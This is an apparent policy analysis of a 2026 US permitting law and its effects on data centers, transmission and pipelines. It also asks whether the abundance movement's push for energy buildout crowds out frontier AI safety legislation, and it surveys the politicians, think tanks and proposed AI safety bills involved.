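Much of the law follows the abundance program of the early 2020s. Abundance writers had asked for narrower reviews, shorter lawsuits and a federal way around states that block power lines, and the law partly provides all three. But many other groups wanted the same things, including pipeline companies, wind and solar developers, construction unions and large manufacturers. They all stood to gain from faster permits, and most had been lobbying for years before anyone used the word "abundance" for a political program.

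The clearest contribution from the movement's side is *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by a power-grid consultancy. Arnold Ventures, which often funds abundance organizations, supported the paper. It estimates that data centers would pay $55 billion in transmission costs under the bill, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Heinrich's office used both figures to promote the bill to Democrats.

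That support is some evidence against the theory that AI companies have captured the movement. John Arnold, who funds Arnold Ventures, sits on Meta's board, yet the paper gave senators a reason to vote for a bill that would charge companies like Meta billions of dollars more. Meta might accept the charge in return for a bigger grid, but a funder that simply served the companies would probably not have paid to publicize the cost.

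Groups at the movement's edges also helped. ClearPath Action, a conservative group that promotes clean energy, endorsed the bill. Its *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026) presents the bill as building on the SPEED Act and on the PERMIT Act, a House bill about water permits. On the left, the climate group Evergreen Action published a long defense of the bill in the week before the House vote. It argued, as abundance writers had since 2022, that clean power can't grow without power lines.

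### Power lines and what data centers pay for them

The law's transmission provisions could help data centers most in the long run. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver*, a fact sheet on the bill as introduced, these provisions strengthen the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's backup authority to approve major interstate lines and let it process applications while states are still conducting their own reviews. Before, a developer generally had to wait until a state had refused the line or gone a year without deciding. Parallel review could therefore save about a year on a contested line, in addition to any time saved by overruling a state.

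The law also requires grid operators to plan transmission lines within and between regions, based on future demand. Unlike faster environmental reviews, this requirement will make it harder for utilities such as Entergy to resist lines that would bring in cheaper power.

The law also requires grid operators to adopt equipment that lets existing lines carry more power, and to automate some of the studies that delay new connections. Wholesale markets must accept small generators and "virtual power plants", which are groups of home batteries and similar devices that one company controls together. The Bureau of Land Management must decide on geothermal drilling permits within 60 days.

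In return, utilities must charge data centers extra for transmission and use the money to lower other customers' charges, Goggin and colleagues explain. Developers must also pay for grid upgrades up front, so that other customers don't have to pay for them if a project fails. In the earlier example of a $3 billion upgrade, a failed data center added $7.50 to a household's monthly bill.

The law's rules for data centers also apply to cryptocurrency mines. Its Ratepayer Protection Floor offers additional protections that states can choose to adopt. States and utilities may also write stricter rules of their own, for example by auctioning spare grid capacity instead of giving it to whoever applied first. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) points out that some large technology companies had promised to protect households from higher bills, but that federal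 law had prevented them from paying the full cost of the upgrades. The new law removes that restriction.

The extra $35 billion is significant for data centers but small for each household. Spread evenly over ten years, it would come to $3.5 billion a year. Customers other than data centers use about 3,900 terawatt-hours a year, based on Berkeley Lab's figures for 2024, so they would save about 90 cents per megawatt-hour. A household that uses 1 megawatt-hour a month would save about $11 a year. Democrats on the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources have advertised a saving of $50 to $78 a year from the whole bill. Most of that would have to come from cheaper wholesale power, which depends on how soon developers finish new lines and plants.

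Data centers must also report their energy use to the federal government, and utilities must separately report what they sell to data centers. Most other large energy users already had to report, but reporting had been voluntary for AI and cryptocurrency companies. The new data should narrow disagreements like the one between the International Energy Agency and Berkeley Lab, which partly concern where companies have installed their chips, though it won't settle how fast demand will grow.

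All of this gives the commission a lot of work. *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (McCarthy, 2026) identifies the main question as which of its new duties the commission will take up first. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that the commission's June 2026 orders to grid operators stopped short of what the administration wanted. If the new pricing rules took the two to five years that the American Action Forum expects for an ordinary rule, they would arrive between late 2028 and late 2031, after developers had signed contracts for many of the data centers due this decade.

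The commission also has little authority over rates on the main Texas grid, so the new pricing may not apply in a state with some of the fastest data-center growth.

### Pipelines, reviews and lawsuits

The law also helps gas. A company that wants to run an interstate pipeline through a river or wetland needs a federal permit, and under the Clean Water Act the state must first certify that the work will meet its water standards. Some states have used this power to stop pipelines they also opposed for reasons other than water quality. In 2016, New York refused a certificate for the Constitution Pipeline, and its developers, led by Williams, abandoned the project four years later.

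BAAJA narrows the states' power to block such pipelines and extends Clean Water Act permits from five years to ten. Alan Armstrong, who ran Williams during the Constitution dispute and is now a Republican senator from Oklahoma, championed the law. According to Heatmap, Williams executives have boasted that their existing pipelines can serve major data-center hubs.

The law changes NEPA, the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the National Historic Preservation Act for projects of all kinds. EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) reports that it also speeds up energy projects on land and offshore. Agencies get firmer deadlines and can study less, and states can take over endangered-species reviews.

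ClearPath Action describes the changes to lawsuits as consistent with *Seven County*, a 2025 Supreme Court case about a proposed crude-oil railway in Utah. The court told judges to defer to agencies on what a NEPA review should cover, and held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells and refineries at either end of the line. Putting similar principles into a statute makes it harder for a later court to retreat from them.

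Opponents now have 150 days to sue. The usual deadline for suing a federal agency had been six years, although Inquisitr gives it as five. The law also limits who can sue and reduces the courts' power to block construction, according to *Trump will sign a bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

The Cardinal-Hickory Creek line gives some idea of what a shorter deadline for lawsuits can do. The Fish and Wildlife Service decided in December 2019 that a crossing was compatible with its refuge, and conservation groups sued about 14 months later. A 150-day limit would have required them to sue by May 2020, almost a year before construction started. They might well have met that deadline, which would have given the judge more time to rule before the utilities built up to the refuge's edge. The limit would not have shortened the seven years that passed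 before the government published a draft review.

**Revoked permits.** The rule that ended the Senate's deadlock makes it much harder for an administration to undo permits that an earlier one lawfully granted. Both parties had a grievance, since Biden revoked the permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline on his first day in office and Trump halted wind farms. The rule should reassure investors in projects that take longer than one presidential term, as nearly all long transmission lines do. Heatmap reports that some lawyers worry it could also let Trump lock in exemptions for favored projects. The rule can't force an administration to grant a permit, so a president who dislikes wind farms can still be slow to approve new ones.

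The law also changes the licensing of nuclear projects, according to the Associated Press, which gives no details. Any effect on data centers would come mostly in the 2030s, because developers of new reactors still have to learn to build them on time.

### Two data centers under the old and new rules

Suppose a company plans two 1-gigawatt data centers on private land. One will run on its own gas plant in a state whose governor opposes new pipelines. The other will draw on the grid, which needs local upgrades soon. Serving further growth cheaply will also require a new power line across three states.

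The gas-powered data center needs a building permit from the county, an air permit from the state, engines or turbines, and a pipeline that crosses a river. Under the old rules, the governor's officials could refuse the pipeline's water certificate and leave the company to fight in court, possibly for years. The new law makes a refusal harder to justify, so the pipeline will probably go ahead. Opponents of its federal wetlands permit now have five months to sue instead of six years.

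But the company still has to wait for its equipment, and the Clean Air Act isn't among the four statutes the law changes. An air-permit dispute held up Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico. A gas-powered data center in a state that welcomes pipelines, such as Texas, gains much less, because nobody there would have refused the certificate.

A grid-connected data center needs the same county permit. Before the law, its developer could join the queue for a small fee and hope that other customers would share the cost of grid upgrades. Now the developer must pay for the upgrades up front. They would cost about $1.4 billion at the cost per gigawatt of Meta's Louisiana project. That is roughly seven weeks of revenue at the rate in IREN's contract with Microsoft, so a developer with a real customer can afford it. Many speculators will probably leave the queue because they have no customer to cover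 the cost. Fewer withdrawn requests would mean fewer repeated studies, which could save serious developers more time than any change to NEPA.

The three-state line would take longer. If its builder applied in 2027 and needed the usual decade, it would open in 2037. Even if parallel reviews, federal approval over one state's objection and shorter lawsuits saved four years, it would open in 2033, too late for the data center's first chips but perhaps in time for its second or third generation.

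| Step | Who needs it | Earlier rules | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local building permit | Both | County or city decides | No change |
| Air permit | Gas-powered | State agency, applying federal rules | Not among the four statutes changed |
| Pipeline across a river or wetland | Gas-powered | State can refuse a water certificate; permits last five years | States have less power to refuse; permits last ten years |
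| Grid upgrades | Grid-connected | Other customers often share the cost | Developer pays up front |
| Interstate power line | Grid-connected | Every state on the route, with weak federal backup | Stronger federal backup; state and federal reviews at the same time |
| Lawsuits over federal permits | Either, if it needs one | Usually up to six years to sue | 150 days to sue |

### Could the law double a data center's energy costs?

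The Rhodium Group estimates that the new rules could double data centers' energy costs and raise a project's total cost by 10 percent. Heatmap reports both numbers without giving the assumptions behind them, such as the starting price of electricity or the charges included.

If doubling the energy bill adds 10 percent to the total cost, energy must make up about a tenth of it. By the Institute for Progress's figures, power accounted for only about 5 percent of the yearly cost of running an H100 chip and its share of a data center. Rhodium may have assumed more expensive electricity or left some of the chips out of the project's cost.

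The estimate is also much higher than the white paper's figure would suggest. An extra $3.5 billion a year comes to about $5 per megawatt-hour if spread over the 649 terawatt-hours that Berkeley Lab expects American data centers to use in 2030, or $18 if spread over their much lower use in 2024. Modo Energy puts the price of grid power at $66 per megawatt-hour, so these charges would raise it by 8 to 28 percent. Rhodium presumably counted more than transmission to reach 100 percent, perhaps including the cost of new power plants or the stricter rules that states may add. "Could double" may also describe the worst case rather than the average.

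The difference matters because the law is supposed to bring data centers back to the grid. At Modo Energy's prices, on-site gas costs $125 per megawatt-hour. Grid power would cost more than that if its price doubled to $132, but it would still be far cheaper if its price rose by between $5 and $18.

In most cases, companies will probably still choose whichever power source is faster. Doubling the price would cost a 1-gigawatt data center about $578 million a year, or 22 days of revenue at IREN's rate. According to Heatmap, the law could make the grid the fastest source of power again, and if it does, companies will pay the new charges. If the grid stays slow, the charges give them one more reason to burn gas on site. In the trade article *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers*, Vincent (2026) also expects the law to affect developers' plans for on-site power and their negotiations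 with utilities.

### What towns and states can still refuse

BAAJA doesn't override local zoning or prevent states and towns from passing moratoria, the two tools that most often stop data centers. Heatmap found that by late November 2026, more than 100 projects worth over $260 billion in proposed investment had been canceled that year after significant local opposition. The new law would have protected those projects only if its promise of lower bills had changed the neighbors' minds.

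Under the law, a Data Center Community Assistance Program will give local governments technical advice on proposals. This could help a county with a small planning staff facing a developer who wants everyone involved to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The law does not ban such agreements or regulate noise or data centers' water use.

Federal land is a possible exception to local control. In Boulder City, Nevada, the local government blocked a data center in the summer of 2026, and the Bureau of Land Management then tried to let the developer build on a federal parcel next to the community. Some activists expect more such cases now that building on or near federal land is easier. So far, conservation advocates have found only 17 applications for data centers on the bureau's land, compared with more than 2,800 data centers planned nationwide. A RAND review in October found that the power lines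 and other construction needed at many federal sites could cost as much as the data center itself.

### A bill for data centers or against them?

Supporters described the law in nearly opposite ways. Trump and the White House said it would enable more data centers, and officials promised $1.5 trillion in energy investment. Senator Whitehouse called it a "bipartisan whack against an industry run amok" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright came closest to combining the two views. He said data center developers must now provide their own power, bring capital up front and make sure their neighbors' electricity prices don't rise. The last claim overstates what the law can do about wholesale prices, which rise with demand even when a data center pays for all the wires it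 needs.

Clean-power companies mostly supported the law. The head of Advanced Energy United, a trade group, blamed "uncertain, outdated, and overly bureaucratic" procedures for keeping clean projects off the grid. The American Clean Power Association had stopped supporting the SPEED Act but praised this law, probably partly because it gave approved permits stronger protection. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, called the law a turning point. Labor groups welcomed it too. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union had backed Sen. Armstrong's earlier permitting bill because delays kept its members from working.

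Most environmental groups opposed the bill. Abigail Dillen of Earthjustice Action said that Americans had just voted to check Trump, not to grant him "two years of greater power with fewer guardrails". She called the bill an affront to tribal sovereignty and warned that it would speed up "dirty data centers" and immigration detention centers. Representative Jared Huffman of California, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, described it as a major rollback of environmental protection and argued that it was really about data centers and their energy supply. *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway'* (Chow, 2026) contains similar complaints.

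Opponents emphasized data centers partly as a tactic. They planned within hours of the bill's release to make the link, according to a leaked transcript that Heatmap cites. Huffman's description is too narrow, since factories, mines, solar farms and public transit gain from the same reviews. But the tactic worked because the connection is real. Data centers are among the largest private construction projects in the country. Blum concedes that the text is mostly about other things but calls it "very much a data center bill" because power is the industry's biggest obstacle.

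Defenders answered the climate objection by arguing that the law would help get transmission lines built. Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026) argues that developers choose gas because current law makes it the fastest power to permit. A pipeline can get its permits in under three years, while a power line can take up to 17. By the estimate Evergreen uses, the country needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage line a year to clean up its electricity. It built about 300 miles in 2024. If the law makes power lines much easier to build and pipelines only a little easier, the balance should shift toward the grid and the wind and solar farms that depend on it.

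This is a good argument about the 2030s. Gas pipelines already had a quick federal route, so the law changes less for them, and even Earthjustice strongly supports the transmission section. The 17-year figure is extreme, though, and a typical line takes about a decade. The argument is weaker for the next few years because pipelines can benefit almost at once and new transmission lines can't. The officials running federal agencies until January 2029 also favor fossil fuels and have tried to block offshore wind. Evergreen's supporters are accepting more gas now for a cleaner grid later, which will be a bad trade if developers never build the lines.

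Some opponents wanted to drop the transmission section because data centers use electricity. Dropping it would have been a mistake on climate grounds, because without new lines the data centers that get built would rely even more on gas.

### A right-wing enterprise?

The day after the signing, The New Republic published *The Abundance Movement Shows Its True Colors*. Regunberg (2026) argues in it that abundance advocates had offered their program as a way for Democrats to win power, and that the law "exposed it as a right-wing enterprise". He also argues that the law will gut the four environmental statutes, and quotes the White House chief of staff, Stephen Miller, calling it the "biggest domestic policy victory in generations".

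The votes give some support to Regunberg's argument. Republicans supplied about four-fifths of the yes votes in the House and three-quarters in the Senate, and most Democrats in both chambers voted no. The abundance movement began by asking why liberal states fail to build clean energy, but it has now helped justify a law that Trump's agencies will carry out, with gas among the first to benefit. Bagley's worry that conservatives would adopt the deregulation without the rest of the program looks reasonable. The law gives the energy commission many new tasks, but supporters advertise its deadlines and limits on lawsuits far more than any new staff.

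Miller's praise, however, shows what the administration expects to gain but little about why others supported the bill. Two Democrats wrote half of it. They obtained federal authority over power lines, mandatory charges for data centers and protection for wind farms that already have permits. A purely Republican bill would probably have included none of these. The SPEED Act, a better example of what House Republicans would pass largely on their own, contained much less on transmission and nothing comparable on charges for data centers. "Right-wing enterprise" describes the coalition that passed the law better than it describes the law or the people who had argued for such a law since 2021.

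### No conditions on AI safety

BAAJA requires AI data centers to pay for the grid and report their energy use. Its sponsors, supporters and opponents describe no provisions about the AI models in those data centers, such as duties to protect model weights, test models or report dangerous incidents. Neither they nor the main press accounts mention any member of Congress trying to add such a duty, though a member may have raised the idea without attracting attention. Heatmap writes that the law "doesn't fix the concerns people have about artificial intelligence" and adds that this was never its goal.

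The omission has ordinary explanations. The four sponsors lead the committees on energy and the environment, which don't usually handle rules for software. Most data centers never need a federal environmental permit, so a security condition attached to those permits would not have applied to them. The Senate vote was only two above the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, so any controversial addition would have been risky.

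But the lack of a legal basis can't be the whole explanation. Congress singled out AI data centers in federal electricity law and made them pay charges that no other industry pays. It could have used the same section to offer faster connections to data centers that met a security standard. This would have resembled the exchange Fist and Datta proposed for Special Compute Zones, but it would also have covered private land, where nearly all data centers are. Nobody involved seems to have considered this part of the bargain, and critics didn't ask for it. Earthjustice, Huffman and Regunberg attacked the law over pollution, tribal rights and Trump's power, so both sides saw AI mainly as a large new customer for electricity.

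This is evidence that the debate was narrow, but only weak evidence of crowding out. No abundance group or legislator is known to have traded away a safety rule to pass BAAJA, and Congress can still put what it leaves out of an energy law into another law.

The law may make it harder for the government to attach conditions to its help later, because it can only bargain with help it is free to withhold. Every developer, careful or reckless, now benefits from shorter reviews, tighter deadlines for lawsuits and a stronger right to keep a permit. On federal land, where Biden had attached security and testing terms to leases, the law makes building easier without restoring those terms. An agency could still write such terms into a new lease, but it would find it harder to add them to a permit it had already granted.

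The law's energy reporting provision could help safety regulators, although that isn't its purpose. The reports should show which data centers are large enough for a frontier training run, information that the government has so far had to gather from companies' announcements and satellite images. A regulator checking a limit like Larsen and Dean's would first need a list of sites to inspect, and the reports could provide one, although electricity use doesn't show whether chips are training a model or serving customers.

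## Whether supporters of the buildout also support safety rules

BAAJA left the safety of AI models to other laws. By the time Trump signed it, members of Congress had made three serious proposals for a law on model safety. Several governors and legislators, two think tanks, and one large foundation have worked on both the buildout and AI rules, but very few of them have combined the two in a single measure.

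### How energy could crowd out safety

The buildout could crowd out safety rules in four ways. Voters and officials have limited attention, and debates over electricity may use it up. Abundance groups could come to depend on AI companies' money. People used to fighting veto points may see a safety rule as another one. And Congress has little time for AI bills of any kind.

Electricity is easier to pay attention to than frontier risk, since voters get a power bill every month and few have seen anything like a stolen model. When House Democrats met in July 2026 to discuss AI policy, a senior aide listed the main subjects as "jobs, energy and child safety", leaving out frontier risk (Guggenheim, *AI & Tech Brief*, 2026). Nine days later, members of the House had a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*,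 2026). Attention can evidently return to frontier risk quickly when something goes wrong.

Industry money could weaken support for safety rules without changing anyone's opinion. For example, a think tank that hopes for a grant from a technology company can choose not to write about model testing. But AI companies and their investors can also fund opposition to safety rules without going through energy groups, and if that money defeats a safety bill, energy will have had little to do with it. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI rules. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said in July 2026 that Democrats "cannot let the AI money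 silence us."

The reason for opposing safety rules that is most specific to the abundance movement is that they can be veto points. A law that requires federal approval before a company releases a model is a veto point, because an agency could stop or delay the release. Someone who has watched environmental reviews grow to 1,700 pages has some reason to expect AI reviews to do the same. If this concern shapes abundance advocates' views, they will probably accept disclosure rules and resist approval rules.

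Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined the Foundation for American Innovation, fits that pattern. In 2024, he opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them and take precautions against catastrophic harm. That October, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, proposed ways to make frontier AI development more transparent.

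The usual complaint about NEPA applies to some safety rules more than others. A rule that requires companies to publish risk documents has the same weakness as NEPA, because it demands a study without limiting harm, though people who dislike veto points find it easier to accept. A rule that requires a model to pass a clear test is less like NEPA, because the company knows what it must achieve. Such a rule could still become a bottleneck if the agency had no deadline or if anyone could sue over its decisions, and abundance writers know more than most people about how to prevent that.

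Competition for legislative time is the easiest mechanism to look for, because Congress publishes its calendar. On September 16, 2026, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act. The same day, two Democrats led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act immediately on AI, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and hire outside auditors.

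One vote on electricity bills takes up very little of the House calendar, so it is weak evidence that energy crowded out safety rules. The House also took up a set of children's safety bills in June. Many senior Democrats also wanted to wait. Guggenheim found that they preferred to hold back the text of a frontier AI law until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House. The aide saw no reason to "negotiate with yourselves" before knowing what that Congress would look like.

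BAAJA took more time than the ratepayer bill. The Senate held seven roll-call votes on it, according to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026). The Senate could not have spent that time on the three current AI proposals, because their sponsors were still writing them. Two appeared in outline on November 19, the day the Senate passed BAAJA, and the third appeared the day Trump signed BAAJA.

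An earlier version of one proposal had been available since July, and leaders had a quick way to pass it if they wanted to. Senators put BAAJA's text into an unrelated bill that the House had passed in April, and *Roll Call 332* (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) still lists the final vote as one on the "Survivor Justice Tax Prevention Act". The priorities of the people who set the schedule therefore explain more than a lack of time does.

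### Why the two aims can go together

A legislature can shorten environmental reviews for power plants and add tests for AI models without contradicting itself, because the two processes check for different risks. An environmental review covers harms such as pollution, which mostly affect a plant's neighbors. A model test can check whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and that risk isn't local because the developer can copy the model to another continent. A legislature can likewise make drug factories easier to build while still requiring trials of new drugs.

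Both aims also need a capable government. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission needs engineers to carry out BAAJA, and an AI regulator needs people who can tell whether a company's tests are any good. Both agencies have to hire through a slow federal process and pay less than the industry would. Abundance writers who want to rebuild state capacity are working on a problem that any serious AI regulator will have. This argument appeals much less to the part of the movement that mainly wants less regulation.

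These are good reasons to think that one person can hold both positions, but they don't show that such a person will work equally hard on both. Testing that requires comparing what people did before and after AI's demand for power became a political issue.

The movement's best-known writers have remained interested in the risks of frontier AI. In a March 2023 column, Klein described researchers who thought AI had a real chance of ending humanity and were building it anyway. He returned to the subject after *Abundance* came out, and in October 2025 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

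Yglesias wants to let AI companies build faster if they pay their way, and he also takes the danger of AI seriously. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), he criticized optimists for calling everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" without finding out what those people believe. He also argued that if data-center construction slowed, a market economy would put much of that money and labor to other uses. He was answering the common argument that slowing AI down would stall the economy because data-center construction accounts for much of recent growth. Anyone who accepts his reply has less reason to give up a safety rule for the sake of growth.

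### Politicians who worked on both

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, has the clearest record of supporting both AI safety rules and easier construction. He wrote SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and then a narrower replacement, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Eleven days later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 79, which allows taller apartment buildings near major transit stops. In June 2025, Newsom had also signed exemptions from the state's environmental review law that drew on another of Wiener's bills.

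Wiener's work on housing didn't stop him from working on AI safety. His safety bill became weaker between 2024 and 2025 because of a veto and strong opposition from technology companies, not because of a deal over energy. His example shows that an abundance politician can support safety rules, but his building bills concern homes and environmental review, so it doesn't show what happens when such a politician has to decide about power for AI.

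Newsom is a more mixed case. He has supported building fairly steadily, but his position on safety rules has depended on how demanding they were. He vetoed SB 1047 because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them. A year later, he signed SB 53. Ten days before that, he had signed a law that lets California join a larger western electricity market, which should make it easier to share power among states. In October 2025, he vetoed a bill that would have made data centers report their water use. The veto-point mechanism and industry pressure both predict that he would accept SB 53's disclosure rules and reject the stronger SB 1047.

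New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, supported new power plants and AI safety rules but later turned against the largest data centers. In June 2025, she directed the state's power authority to develop at least 1 gigawatt of new nuclear capacity. That December, she signed the RAISE Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Before signing, she negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In July 2026, she halted permits for the largest data centers for one year. Her record is hard to describe as either crowding out or coexistence, because she slowed one part of the buildout after signing a safety law.

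In October 2024, Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, who later spoke at Abundance 2025, announced Operation Gigawatt, a plan to double the state's power production in ten years. He had signed a law that March requiring some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, and a year later he signed another on mental-health chatbots. He has also opposed federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. The two Utah laws protect consumers from misleading or harmful products, but they don't require developers to test models for dangerous abilities or protect model weights. Cox's record therefore shows that someone can support both the buildout and AI regulation, but it is much weaker evidence of support for rules on frontier risk.

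In May 2024, Senator Martin Heinrich and three other senators, including Schumer and the South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds, published a plan for AI legislation. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defense, and asked committees to consider rules based on a model's capabilities and risks. The plan imposed no duties on companies. Two years later, Heinrich helped write BAAJA, a detailed electricity law with no terms on model safety. This sequence is consistent with crowding out, but any senior Democrat on the energy committee would have worked on a permitting law, whether or not he cared about AI.

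Other politicians have favored one aim and opposed the other. Ted Cruz of Texas voted for BAAJA, according to a news item in *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker by the public-lands group More Than Just Parks. In 2025, he led an effort to pass a measure in the Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, and Cruz voted for removal in the end.

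Josh Hawley took the opposite position. In September 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring frontier developers to submit to federal testing. A year later, they were pressing leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Both voted against BAAJA. Hawley objected that it threatened farmers' land and favored data centers at farmers' expense, according to Bommarito Consulting, but he did not say that more electricity would make AI dangerous.

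The Trump administration has changed more than any of these politicians. In July 2025, it removed security and testing conditions from federal support for data centers. By December 2026, it was in effect approving frontier models before their release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*. A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The administration did this while still supporting the buildout. The most likely cause is the year's series of AI incidents. If so, events can overcome whatever crowding out took place in 2025, but only after some of the harm has happened.

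### Think tanks and their funders

The Institute for Progress kept working on security after *Compute in America*. In August 2025, it published *The Launch Sequence*, a set of proposed projects to speed up the benefits of AI and prepare for its risks, including one to rewrite old, insecure software with AI's help. Most of these are research or engineering projects that a government or foundation could fund, not legal duties on AI companies. The institute is therefore a good example of a group that combines an energy program with concern about frontier risk, but a weaker example of one that supports safety rules.

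The Foundation for American Innovation wanted disclosure rules as well as faster construction, while the Abundance Institute opposed state AI laws. Neither group, nor the Institute for Progress, is known to have cut back its work on frontier risk to work on energy. The Institute for Progress took up AI security and AI's power supply together, so it had little earlier work on frontier AI to cut.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a better test because it funded AI safety for years before it created an abundance program. In February 2025, it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to award roughly $40 million in five months. A month later, it announced its $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund, which it planned to spend over three years, or about $40 million a year. It has also funded the Institute for Progress, which works on both AI safety and abundance.

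These figures count against the simplest form of crowding out, in which a funder moves money from safety to growth, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Other donors contributed to the abundance fund, but the foundation's own share might otherwise have gone to safety. Checking this would require annual totals for both programs, starting before 2025. The totals would need to separate technical research from work on laws, because a safety grant to a university laboratory doesn't help pass a testing requirement.

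At an event in San Francisco in July 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told people working on AI safety to expect "world historical increases" in giving, funded by the fortunes of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic. With that much new money, a foundation could fund both AI safety and efforts to build power lines. But safety groups would then depend on wealth from AI companies, much as critics say abundance groups already do.

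### Three safety bills and the vote on permits

According to Hashim and colleagues, each of the three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who does the testing and what a company must do before releasing a model.

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its five cosponsors. It would have required transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with more duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A June draft would also have blocked state AI laws for three years, according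 to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's revised version drops the block on state laws, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to check companies' work. Obernolte was still talking with Trahan in early December but had not joined the new bill.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on December 3, would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would again do the checking. Schiff had argued for rules in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), writing that he had been hearing about an "existential threat to humankind" for years.

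**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve. The Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work and leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

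All three would create a veto point in the ordinary sense, since each lets the government stop a model. MONITOR applies this power to every advanced model, while FRONTIER keeps it in reserve. An abundance advocate who dislikes approvals on principle should therefore find FRONTIER the easiest to support.

The table below lists the sponsors alongside the vote on BAAJA. It gives party totals for four House members and more specific results for Schiff and Beyer. The House figures come from Incumbent's vote tracker, *H.R. 2347, as amended (Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026)* (2026), and Schiff's vote comes from More Than Just Parks.

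| Lawmaker | AI proposal | BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Schiff, Democrat | MONITOR Act | Voted no |
| Don Beyer, Democrat | SAFE AI Act | Not among the 46 House Democrats who voted yes |
| Sara Jacobs, Democrat | SAFE AI Act | Party: 46 yes, 165 no |
| Celeste Maloy, Republican | SAFE AI Act | Party: 202 yes, 11 no |
| Lori Trahan, Democrat | FRONTIER Act, both versions | Party: 46 yes, 165 no |
| Jay Obernolte, Republican | FRONTIER Act, original version | Party: 202 yes, 11 no |

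Schiff and Blumenthal voted against BAAJA and Beyer didn't vote for it, but these three cases are almost no evidence that lawmakers who want safety rules dislike the buildout. Most Democrats didn't support the bill either, with only 14 of the 45 Democratic senators and 46 of the 214 House Democrats voting yes. Even if writing an AI bill had no connection with the vote on permits, there would be about a 37 percent chance that two Democratic senators and one House Democrat picked at random had all failed to vote yes.

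Hawley's no vote is more unusual, since only two of the 49 Republican senators who voted opposed the bill. The other was Rounds, who had worked with Heinrich on the 2024 AI plan. Two senators are too few to show that Republicans who worry about AI are turning against its power supply, and Hawley gave a different reason for his vote.

A lawmaker can want more power plants and safer AI and still have voted against BAAJA. Catherine Cortez Masto, who had co-written an earlier permitting bill, opposed the final text because of its effect on tribes. Raphael Warnock of Georgia said he supported permitting reform but wanted stronger protection for air and water and more local say over data centers. House Democratic leaders objected partly because the bill did not guarantee that the administration would follow through on low-carbon projects, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill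 that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026).

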